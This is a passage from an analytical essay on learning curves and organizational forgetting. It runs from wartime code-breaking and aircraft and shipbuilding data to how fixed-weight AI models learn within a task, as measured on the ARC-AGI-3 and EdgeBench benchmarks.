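The delays between jobs became shorter, which faster relays cannot explain. The average idle time from one job to the next fell from 34 minutes in May 1943 to 16 in October 1944, and the average wait between the end of a job and stripping the machine fell from 32 minutes to 8. In June 1943, 11% of finished jobs waited more than an hour for the order to strip; a year later, only about 1% did. Idle time also depended on the supply of work. It rose from 20 minutes to 25 in June 1944, when the invasion of Normandy changed priorities and left the bombes short of jobs.

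According to the same tables, the total bombe time used per job fell from 375 minutes in September 1943 to 269 in October 1944, a saving of 106 minutes. Better handling between jobs explains roughly 33 minutes of this, or a little under a third. Idle time fell by 15 minutes and stripping by 14, and setting up the machine was about 4 minutes quicker by July 1944, after which Hut 6 stopped recording that stage. The rest of the saving came from doing fewer runs per job and spending less time on each, but the tables do not show how much of that was due to practice and how much to new machines.

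*The History of Hut 6* credits the improvement largely to better communication between the sections involved. It also says the records repeatedly drew attention to delays, so staff could change their routines. This explanation comes from the people who kept the records and deserves some caution, but the other evidence is consistent with it. The National Archives catalogue lists an analysis of processing delays in bombe work from April 1943, the month before the regular statistics began. The recorded delays then shrank, in some cases by three-quarters, without requiring operators to work faster by hand.

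There is little sign that the bombe section became less accurate as it got faster. It also counted jobs "missed", apparently those that should have been solved but were not. By the end of 1941 it had missed 39 jobs and solved 844, or about one miss for every 22 successes. Over the whole war, it missed about one job for every 40 it solved.

Labour per job probably fell further than machine time per job. The bombe section had about 13 people per machine at the end of 1942 and between 9 and 10 at the end of the war. If a bombe did no more jobs a day in 1942 than in September 1943, labour per job had roughly halved by April 1945. That is a substantial fall, but much smaller than the nine-tenths fall at Boeing's Seattle plant.

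### The newcomers who overtook the veterans

The American unit's learning curve is cleaner because the unit started from nothing. In May 1944 it was operating one bombe, and its operators, checkers and repairmen were still in training. It averaged 32 runs per machine per day that month. A year later, with ten bombes, it averaged 73.3. The average time per run, including set-up and waiting, had fallen from 45 minutes to just under 20.

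The 6812th Signal Security Detachment attributed this to the men's growing experience and to the additional machines. Better repair work made only a small difference. Time out of action fell from 247.5 hours in January 1945 to 69 in April, but for ten machines running around the clock, that is only a drop from about 3% of the available time to 1%. Errors became less frequent relative to output. The unit had to repeat between 5.2 and 8.5 runs per machine per day throughout, which was at least 16% of the total at the start and at most 12% at the end.

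By the end it was also outperforming the British, who had run bombes for four years longer. One of its reports puts the lead at about 25% and another at about 38%. The British tables support a figure in between, since its 73.3 is a third more than the British average of 55 in March 1945. The comparison is not entirely fair because the stations may have had different machines and mixes of jobs.

Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance depends on an organization's own accumulated experience. The Americans started with much of what the British had learned and then improved on it. They had a manual that covered everything from the seven steps for plugging up a machine to the tests for finding a short circuit, and each man had to understand it thoroughly before work began. Their commanding officer had graphs of the output of every watch and every machine, and Bletchley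 sent each station monthly figures for comparison with the others.

### Learning in the harder part of the work

Running bombes was factory-like work. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) argues that the whole organization had come to resemble a factory, contrary to the popular picture of a few eccentric geniuses. The 6812th Signal Security Detachment's *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding* describes how work passed from one stage to the next in late 1944. Intercept stations sent in 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day, a registration room sorted them by key, the code-breakers prepared cribs, and a machine room assigned the jobs to outstations. Thinking of the cribs, however, was closer to research.

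Experience also helped here, though much less predictably. Hut 6 first broke Corncrake, a key that carried reports on V-2 rocket trials, in May 1944, when a code-breaker noticed an operator's predictable settings. When that approach ran out, the section broke more days by trying a poor standard opening on many messages. The code-breakers noticed only then that messages to one station often began with the same address. This crib soon broke eight days in one week and eventually accounted for two-thirds of all the Corncrake days that Hut 6 solved. *The History of Hut 6* concludes that the best way into a key may not be clear until people have broken it many times by worse methods.

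This kind of knowledge applied to only one key and became useless when the Germans stopped sending the message. Corncrake's traffic ended in July, about ten weeks after the first break. Code-breakers kept a more general understanding of where to look. They knew that operators get lazy, that routine reports keep their wording, and that they could use a message sent in two ciphers to break the harder one. Most of the breaks into Roulette, a police key, came from comparing two versions of the same message in this way.

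Bletchley also tried to organize such learning in another section, led by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, which used early electronic machines to attack Tunny, a German teleprinter cipher. *General Report on Tunny*, a history that members of the section wrote after the war, records that output rose from two or three messages a week in mid-1943 to 358 in the last week of March 1945 (Michie and Good, 2001). The staff grew from about 20 to 325, so weekly output per person rose roughly tenfold. But ten Colossus computers arrived over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from learning.

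The section's early trouble was similar to Boeing's. Its machines read messages from punched paper tape, and one missing letter in the middle could ruin the whole attempt. Michie and Good report a general belief that wrong tapes caused much of the early lack of success. The staff responded by making every tape twice, independently, and comparing the two. Any newcomer could follow this procedure, just as any newcomer at Boeing could use the templates that made aircraft parts fit.

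For less routine knowledge, Newman's section relied on rotating its code-breakers, who changed jobs and colleagues every week and took turns at research. They had most of their important ideas during ordinary operational work. They wrote these up in research logs, discussed them at a weekly meeting, and developed them when their turn for research came. Frequent moves made administration somewhat less efficient, so the section later kept people in the most demanding jobs for three weeks.

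The logs were less useful to the several hundred Wrens, members of the women's naval service who ran the machines, because most could not follow the mathematics. Seminars for Colossus operators worked much better. Maintenance engineers also needed some months of experience to become fully effective, and those who had missed formal instruction learned on the job and taught one another.

### Measured cases from laboratories and software teams

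Peacetime research has produced few records as detailed as these. Some of the best evidence comes from development work, where projects are similar enough to compare. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) studied 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for new drugs. Chemical synthesis rests on well-established theory, so teams developing processes for synthesized drugs could learn a good deal in the laboratory before moving to a factory. Biotechnology had less theory, so laboratory results predicted full-scale production less well, and teams had more reason to learn under conditions close to those of the actual plant.

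This evidence concerns how teams learn rather than how fast they improve, and 23 projects is a small sample. But it suggests that the value of experience depends on how well theory predicts results. When theory predicts them well, a team can replace some of the practice with calculation and small experiments, but otherwise it may have to try things in the place where they will be used.

In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied an Indian software services company. They compared how teams performed according to the kinds of experience their members had. Plotting hours against units would have made little sense, because software projects differ and the company constantly formed new teams for them. Years at the company were not consistently related to performance. Teams did better when their members had spent longer in their particular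 roles and when they had worked with each other more often.

As with the idle time at Bletchley, part of the gain from familiarity came from how work passed between people. Hut 6 could write down a better routine for passing on jobs, but familiarity between colleagues lasts only while they stay together. The study is observational, and managers may have kept teams together because they were good, so familiarity may not have caused all of the gain.

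### Why a field can slow down while its researchers improve

The best-known measurements of research as a whole point the other way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate of the result ÷ effective number of researchers

The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher had become about one-eighteenth as productive. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved roughly every 13 years.

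This contradicts the learning curve less than it seems to, because the two measure different things. A learning curve measures the labour needed to do a similar task again, while research productivity measures the percentage improvement in a technology per researcher. Percentage improvements also shrink along an ordinary learning curve. Under Wright's formula, building one more unit after the nth lowers the labour per unit by a fraction of about b/n. On an 80% curve this is 0.32% at unit 100 but only 0.032% at unit 1,000, even though the plant is still on the same curve and is far more efficient than before.

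Rising difficulty adds to the effect. People tend to solve the easy problems first, and Hut 6 was no exception. A day of Orange traffic with predictable settings was easy to break, while the remaining days were expensive and often stayed unbroken. Suppose the difficulty of the nth problem, measured as the hours a novice would need, grows as n^a, while experience reduces the hours by the usual factor of n^(−b). The hours that an observer records are then:

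h(n) = h(1) × n^(a − b)

If researchers are on an 80% curve and problems become 25% harder with each doubling, the two effects cancel, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the records show no improvement. If problems become 50% harder, recorded hours rise by 20% with each doubling, so a group learning as fast as a good factory appears to be getting worse. Without an independent measure of difficulty, an analyst cannot separate a from b.

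A change in the mix of problems can also look like learning. Bletchley's first group of high-speed bombes went from about 19 runs per machine per day in October 1943 to 119 in August 1944. In October nearly all of their jobs came from the naval section, whose most difficult keys used a fourth wheel and so had 26 times as many positions to search. By August three-quarters of the jobs came from Hut 6, whose jobs needed only three wheels. The machines also became more reliable, but much of the sixfold increase must have come from shorter runs.

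### The parts of research that repeat

Research groups can get around this problem by measuring the tasks that stay much the same from one project to the next. At Bletchley these included preparing tapes, setting up machines, checking stops, and passing work from one section to another. In a drug laboratory they include routine assays and purification runs, and in software they include testing, code review and releases. Most experimental fields also have equipment to calibrate, data to clean and standard analyses to run. A group can time these tasks and count the errors, as Hut 6 did, even when the scientific question is new.

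Choosing the question, thinking of an approach and recognizing an unexpected result are much less repetitive. Practice may well help with these too, as it did with Corncrake, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

The split limits how much a research group can gain from its routine work alone. Let r be the share of its hours that goes on repeating tasks, and s the share of the original time that those tasks need after practice. The total labour, as a share of what it was at the start, is:

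1 − r + r × s

If a group spends half of its hours on repeating tasks, ten doublings on an 80% curve cut the time for those tasks to about 11% of the original, but the whole project still needs 55% of its original hours. Further practice at the repeating tasks can never bring that total below 50%. If the other problems have meanwhile become twice as hard, the project takes longer than it did at the beginning.

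## What happens to the gain when workers leave or production stops?

In Wright's formula, experience accumulates and is never lost. The first airplane off the line counts as much towards today's productivity as the one finished yesterday, even if everyone who built the first has left. Yet Bletchley Park lost useful knowledge whenever the Germans changed a procedure, and factories lose it when people resign, a line stands idle or the product changes. Economists call this loss organizational forgetting, and their estimates of its speed differ widely.

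### The forgetting model

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, altered the learning curve to allow for forgetting. They replaced cumulative output with an experience stock, K, which shrinks every month and grows with new production:

K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here q(t−1) is last month's output and λ is the share of the stock that survives a month. Labour per unit is h(t) = c × K(t)^(−b), where K(t) is the stock and c is a constant. If λ is 1, none of the stock is lost, so K is cumulative output and the equation is the same as Wright's.

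They applied the model to the American yards that built Liberty ships and estimated that a yard would have only 3.2% of its experience stock left after a year without production. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.75 a month, since 0.75^12 ≈ 0.032.

Such a low λ also limits what a yard can gain while it is working. If output is steady at q ships a month, the stock stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly addition:

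K = λK + q, so K = q / (1 − λ) = q / 0.25 = 4q

The stock of experience levels off at four months' production. A yard that starts from nothing reaches 82% of that level in six months and 97% in a year, and after that it stops improving however many more ships it builds. A yard that launches ten ships a month has the effective experience of 40 ships, even when it has delivered 500. On an 80% curve, it would need about 2.3 times as many hours per ship as a yard that had built 500 and forgotten nothing.

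### Why a quarter a month is hard to believe

λ combines the losses from workers leaving, from the skills of those who stay getting rusty, and from changes in the work that make old knowledge irrelevant. A loss of 25% a month is hard to explain by any one of these. If departures were the only cause and the people who left were as experienced as the average worker, a quarter of the workforce would have to leave every month, and only about 3% of the original workers would remain after a year. A welder who welds every day is unlikely to forget much about welding. The Liberty ship was a standard design, so changes in the work probably didn't make much knowledge irrelevant.

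The estimate is even harder to explain given Boeing's Seattle plant, where labour hours kept falling despite rapid turnover. Mishina notes that nearby shipyards competed for the same workers on wages, and absenteeism reached 10.8% in December 1943. Mishina argues that the workforce as a whole could not accumulate what it learned. If the gain at the shipyards was also stored mainly outside the workers, their departure cannot explain why it vanished so fast, but if it was stored in the workers, Boeing's success without retaining its own workers still needs explaining.

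Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives and found rates of forgetting much smaller than earlier estimates, and possibly zero. The new records let Thompson control for the mix of ships each yard was building. A yard that switches to a less familiar ship will need more hours for a while, and an analyst who can't see the switch may attribute the extra hours to forgetting.

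Popular accounts give Thompson's result a more definite number. The complexity scientist César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the loss at 3–6% a month, compared with 15–25% for Argote and colleagues. At 6% a month, an idle yard would lose about half of its stock of knowledge in a year. But Thompson's own summary leaves open the possibility that the shipbuilders forgot nothing measurable, which a range starting at 3% excludes.

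On an 80% curve, a yard that reopened after a year's closure would need about three times as many hours per ship as before if λ were 0.75, but only about 17% more if λ were 0.96.

### An airliner that became harder to build

Forgetting is hard to detect in wartime production data because output usually rose fairly smoothly. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that smooth data may fit a 20% saving per doubling with no forgetting as well as they fit a 25% saving with some forgetting. Researchers can tell the two apart only if production slows and then picks up again.

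Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, met that condition. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, making between 4 and 42 a year, and lost several billion dollars on the programme. The company gave Benkard its direct labour figures for individual aircraft, which were complete for the first 238.

Up to the 112th aircraft, hours per aircraft followed an ordinary learning curve, falling by about 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. The 112th took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth of the first one's total. Hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. A learning curve based only on cumulative output cannot produce this rise.

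When Benkard added forgetting to the equation, the unexplained variation fell by about four-fifths. The preferred estimate of λ is 0.96 a month, so 61% of the experience stock remains after a year. At steady output, the stock would level off at 25 months' production rather than four. Forgetting at this rate still sets a minimum for labour hours, but a plant takes years to get near it.

Benkard considered several other explanations. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump in air travel, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked after output had recovered. There was also a strike in the last three months of 1977, but the plant was already making very few aircraft by then, and adding the strike to the equation explained almost nothing.

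The rival explanation that making two versions at once took extra labour is harder to dismiss. Lockheed introduced a new model, the L-1011-500, in 1978, and an equation without forgetting, but with extra hours for every aircraft built after that date, fits the figures almost as closely as Benkard's preferred one. However, hours had started to rise before the new model arrived, and for about two years afterwards the new model itself became steadily less efficient to build, although the number of versions in production had not changed. This argument from timing is reasonable, but it relies on one episode at one company.

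The proposed explanation for the loss is mostly that people changed jobs. Airliner production is slow manual work in which a crew may spend four weeks on one assembly, so a worker repeats a given task only a few times a year. Lockheed's union agreement gave senior workers first claim on vacancies and let them displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One opening could move as many as ten people. When orders recovered, the company had to train new recruits and retrain many existing staff for the jobs they had moved into. The organization had lost experience even if no individual had forgotten anything. Benkard had no employment records to test this explanation, and relied largely on industry executives and the trade press for the claim that workers' own skill is important.

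### Losing experience without losing anyone

The L-1011-500 is also a measure of how much experience survives a change of product. It had a shorter fuselage than the standard model, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. Lockheed built both in the same plants, and in later years on a single line with the same workers. In Benkard's equation, each aircraft of one type adds only about 0.7 of an aircraft to the experience stock for the other. With an exponent of −0.63, the labour for the first L-1011-500, relative to a standard model built at the same moment, was:

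0.70^(−0.63) ≈ 1.25

The first one therefore took about 25% more labour. If Lockheed had split its production equally between the two types from then on, each would have continued to cost about 11% more than if the company had made only one. Presumably, less than 70% of the experience gained on a completely different airliner would transfer.

Forgetting also makes the hours needed per aircraft depend on the pace of production, which is not a factor in Wright's formula. Benkard estimated how many hours of work the same number of aircraft would have taken on other schedules. With one model and a steady 20 aircraft a year, the average is about 374,000 hours per aircraft. At 40 a year, it is about 325,000, or 13% less, because experience has less time to decay between aircraft.

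### The case against forgetting at Lockheed

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski think simpler causes explain most of the rise in hours. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) summarizes their argument. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, and knew how often missing parts disrupted production. Airlines sometimes caused these shortages by demanding parts from unfinished aircraft to repair the ones they were already flying.

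Part of their evidence comes from strikes, when assembly workers were away but supervisors and managers kept working on the line. On both the MD-80 and the L-1011, costs rose slightly around the time of a strike and quickly returned to normal. Their model of production costs, which included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, closely matched the actual costs of the MD-80, even through a period when costs rose as output increased.

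The small rise in costs is only weak evidence against Benkard's estimate. At a λ of 0.96, three months without production would leave 88% of the stock of experience and raise labour hours by about 8%. At a λ of 0.75, hours would rise by about a third even on an 80% curve, so the strikes are strong evidence against forgetting at that speed. The quick recovery is a bigger problem for Benkard. Under the forgetting model with a λ of 0.96, a plant that has returned to steady production closes only 4% of the remaining gap in experience each month.

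Neither Benkard nor Kleiner and colleagues had figures for parts shortages at Lockheed. Kleiner and colleagues used a substitute measure and concluded that forgetting is real but much smaller than Benkard found. A λ of 0.96 is probably best read as the fastest forgetting that the L-1011 figures can support.

### Departures and rusty skills among ambulance crews

None of these factory studies could follow individual workers, so they could not separate the experience lost when people left from the experience that faded in those who stayed. David and Brachet (2011) could separate the two in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* because their records identify the paramedic on every ambulance run. They calculated each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 runs to accidents, assaults and other injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance by the time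 from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the closest crew, so experienced paramedics do not systematically get easier cases.

David and Brachet first treated each ambulance company as a single unit, as the factory studies had to, and found that it kept about 70% of its experience stock from one quarter to the next, or roughly 25% over a year. They then measured the experience of current and departed paramedics separately. The experience of paramedics who were still employed kept 77% of its value each quarter, or 35% over a year, while that of paramedics who had left kept only 37% each quarter, or about 2% over a year. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of total forgetting to turnover and 38% to fading skills.

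At these rates, an ambulance company's stock of experience would level off at about 4.4 quarters' worth of runs if nobody left. If the company replaced its entire staff every quarter, so that all past experience belonged to people who had gone, the stock would level off at about 1.6 quarters' worth. This extrapolates well beyond the turnover that any of these companies had, but it suggests that a fully replaced workforce would operate with a little over a third of the experience of a permanent one.

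This loss of experience would have only a small effect on patients. A 50% increase in a paramedic's experience shortened a run by only about 40 seconds, so halving the stock of experience would add about a minute to a 36-minute run. On an 80% curve, the same loss would raise labour per unit by 25%. The damage therefore depends on how much experience helped in the first place, as well as on the rate of forgetting.

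Skills faded partly through lack of use. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call added about one second to the next one. David and Brachet found no reliable benefit from experience with medical emergencies such as strokes and heart attacks, so practice at other work did not clearly make up for time away from injury calls.

Ambulance work is close to an extreme case because there are few places other than the crew to store experience. A crew of two does almost the whole job, and the company has to send the closest crew to a difficult patient, even if its best paramedic is on another one. Turnover would therefore probably do more harm here than in a factory, which can also store experience in jigs, templates and a planning department.

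The ambulance study also casts doubt on using a company's turnover rate to test the effect of departures, as researchers without individual records have usually done. In Mississippi, the rate made little or no difference once David and Brachet allowed for differences between areas, even though departures were the main cause of forgetting. The rate doesn't distinguish between losing a veteran and losing a beginner, so a factory study that finds no effect of turnover may have used too crude a measure.

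The estimates are easier to compare when they are all converted to months:

| Setting | Share of the stock kept after a month | Share kept after a year | Level of the stock at steady output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 0.75 | 3% | 4 months' production |
| Liberty ships, later estimate as Hidalgo gives it | 0.94 to 0.97 | 48% to 69% | 17 to 33 months' production |
| L-1011 airliner | 0.96 | 61% | 25 months' production |
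| Mississippi ambulance companies | 0.89 | 24% | about 9 months' runs |

### New crews on an existing line

Adding a second shift to a factory is a fairly clean test of where the factory's experience is stored, because the new crew has the same machines, instructions and product but none of the first crew's practice. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*, treat the amount that carries over to a new shift as evidence of where an organization's knowledge is embedded. If all of it were in the equipment and procedures, the second shift should match the first almost at once, whereas if it were all in the workers, the second shift should start about where the first did and improve in the same way.

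In car assembly, most of the gain seems to stay with the plant when workers leave. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed production data from one plant of a major carmaker to trace how it acquired, passed on and stored knowledge. They found that workers were an important channel for acquiring knowledge but did not retain most of it. They regard this as consistent with the systems the plant used to measure and improve productivity.

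The phrase "learning by doing" covers two roles, finding problems and keeping them solved. A company that depends on workers for the first does not necessarily depend on the same workers for the second. A worker may be the only person in a position to notice that a door panel keeps catching, but the plant may not need that worker once somebody has corrected the fixture and changed the instructions. Boeing's suggestion scheme worked in the same way.

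The findings from the car plant and the ambulance companies are therefore consistent. An assembly line repeats the same operations in the same place, so an engineer can build a correction into the line. Most of what paramedics learn concerns quick diagnosis, routes and judgement under pressure, and much less of that can be built into the ambulance.

### What outlasts the people who learned it

Experience lasts best when people use it to change the process, as they did at Boeing and probably at the car plant. But these changes are specific to a particular product. A jig made for one fuselage is of little use for a fuselage of another length, even if the same workers stay.

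Personal skill is much less durable, fading even in a worker who stays but rarely does the job or moves to a different one. Managers can slow the loss, though the remedies may conflict. In David and Brachet's example, flexible hours may persuade paramedics to stay, while strict scheduling may keep their skills fresher by preventing long gaps between calls. They also argue that a company which fails to record its experience leaves current workers with nothing to refresh their memories and new ones with nothing to learn from.

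Relying on personal skill can discourage improvement. Aircraft executives told Benkard that they avoided changing a production process once it was running, because even a change intended to raise efficiency disrupted workers' routines and could reduce productivity. A plant that keeps more of its experience in tools and instructions also incurs costs when it changes a process, but it does not have to wait for thousands of people to relearn their jobs.

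Knowing what to do when the written procedure fails is the skill least certain to survive when workers leave. Newcomers can learn it if they work beside veterans for long enough, and most of these organizations had some such overlap. Boeing, for example, sent experienced staff to its new plants. At Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, the supervisors who ran the line during strikes still knew how to build the airplane when the workers came back.

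Because of this overlap, even a workforce with very high turnover is an imperfect model for AI instances. People left these organizations a few at a time, and someone who knew the work was nearly always there to teach the next arrival. None of these studies covered an organization that replaced everyone at once and kept only its tools and files. An AI instance that starts work without its predecessor's context is in that position.

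## How much can a model with fixed weights learn within one task?

An AI instance that starts with none of its predecessors' context can still improve a great deal before its own task ends. It does this by in-context learning, which works as a loop. Each time the model takes an action, a, such as a command or a move in a game, the harness adds the action and its result, r, to the context, C:

C(t+1) = C(t) + a(t) + r(t)

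The model then samples its next action a from P(a | C(t+1), W). For example, after a program crashes because a file is missing, a command that creates the file becomes far more likely than it was one step earlier.

A model with fixed weights can use new information in this way because of how it was trained. It predicts the next word of a long document better if it picks up names, definitions and patterns from earlier pages, so training favours weights that let it do so. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can reproduce the effect of a few training steps on the examples in its context without changing any weights.

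Progress of this kind is uneven over a long task. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 134 difficult tasks, agents work on each task for at least twelve hours. An agent running GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational wave that physicists detected. It submitted 224 versions, which an automatic judge scored. It needed the first eleven to get a stable analysis running. Later, when broad changes had stopped helping, the scores showed that the weakest part was the estimated speed and separation of the two objects that produced the wave. The agent concentrated on this and raised that part's score from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour. The best overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the whole run, but only 27 of the 224 submissions improved it by at least 0.1 points.

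### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning, because the player starts without even knowing the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of turn-based puzzle games in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers at most seven actions. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they keep the games used for official scores private. The first level is easy so that players can learn the controls. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who learns nothing gets stuck.

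Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The score for a level compares the AI with people who completed it:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed, and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the total and the last for a third. An instance that matched the human baseline on the first level and got no further would score 6.7%.

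At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it was mostly failing to learn even the introductory levels efficiently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, both in July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, though GPT-6 used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, which is the same for every model, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness.

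A score near 70% can come from different kinds of performance. An instance that finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline would get 70%. One that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels but did not finish the last would get 67%.

Developers changed the weights between March and November, but not during a game. The models got better at learning in context. It is less clear how general that ability is. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on many games of the same kind, and a person who has played a hundred similar games will pick up the next one faster. Opus 5 made the largest jump of the summer, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains. It named reinforcement learning and targeted data labelling as plausible reasons for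 the jump, which Anthropic had not explained.

Success at the games also doesn't guarantee success at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, though poor learning is only one possible reason.

### What an instance loses along the way

How much an instance learns depends heavily on what the harness keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

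The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the harness kept at most about 42 pictures. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so an instance that played it as efficiently as a person would have lost the start of the level before reaching the end.

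OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The company was testing its own model and did not report the effect of each setting separately, but ARC Prize later found a similar difference with GPT-6 Astra.

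By then the standard harness carried forward any notes the model wrote. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares that harness with one that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score with only the model's own notes | Score with reasoning kept and compaction |
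|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's notes were good. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, and a single line could record the turn and the player's position, inventory and direction. Even so, the two harnesses were 36 points apart at maximum effort. An instance that writes notes has to choose what to record before it knows what it will need, and it loses whatever it leaves out. With the fuller record, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

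The higher figures are for the whole system, and they are the better ones to compare with a factory's learning curve. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is one example of an article that discounts them. ARC Prize told The Decoder that it uses a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair, which is a good reason when the aim is to rank models.

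A harness can, however, contain knowledge that people worked out in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few other games. On another game it scored 0% both ways. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This method of scientific testing is general, but the instances did not discover it themselves. The method raised the score on the public games to about 99% with no change to the weights, though Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

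Compaction works well for these games partly because their rules fit into a few lines. A long engineering or research task produces more detail that might matter later, and a summary has to drop most of it. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. Both versions could keep files in a workspace, but the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve. Workspace files and summaries therefore did not fully replace the original text.

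OpenAI notes that a model can perform slightly worse when its context window is fuller, so keeping everything is not always best. In ByteDance's test, the benefit of the extra information evidently outweighed any such loss.

When the session ends, the instance loses all of its context unless someone has saved it. This loss corresponds to λ = 0 in the forgetting model. By contrast, the most pessimistic estimate for the Liberty shipyards is that they kept 3% of their experience stock after a year without production.

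### Do instances keep improving over longer tasks?

AI agents tested in 2024 made quick early progress on research problems but gained little from extra time. RE-Bench, published that year by the evaluation group METR, compared agents with human experts on seven machine learning research problems at several time limits. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

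*EdgeBench* now provides the most detailed measurements over longer periods. Its tasks include scientific data analysis, software engineering, optimization and mathematical proofs. Averaged over all of them, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. For every model in the study, the average follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

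S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steep the curve is. A ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a β of 1 reproduce Opus 4.8's averages to within half a point. On that curve, extending a run from two hours to four adds 6.5 points, while extending from twelve hours to twenty-four adds fewer than two. Scores on individual tasks are much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

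The best score so far would also rise for an agent that learned nothing and kept guessing. To rule this out, ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour attempts. Nothing carried over between the separate attempts, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, a gain of 6.9 points, or about a fifth, for the continuous runs.

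Learning probably explains only part of that gain. The continuous run also kept its half-finished programs, so it could complete work that needed more than two hours, while each new attempt had to rebuild everything. A fairer test would give a fresh instance the unfinished files but not the history of what had failed. Even without that test, the comparison shows that experience within a task helps, and that an instance reaches most of the continuous run's final performance after two hours of practice.

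Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points, the improvement over two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). ByteDance estimates that this learning speed doubles about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their best result, so the gains came not only from submitting more often. Each model's weights were fixed during the test, so the faster learning must have come from the training and harness that developers had given it beforehand.

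These results do not show whether people still gain more than agents from extra time, as they did in RE-Bench. ByteDance recorded an average of 57 hours of expert effort per task but did not publish hourly scores for the experts. Its curves show the agents' progress slowing, and human progress on the same tasks might slow as well.

### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

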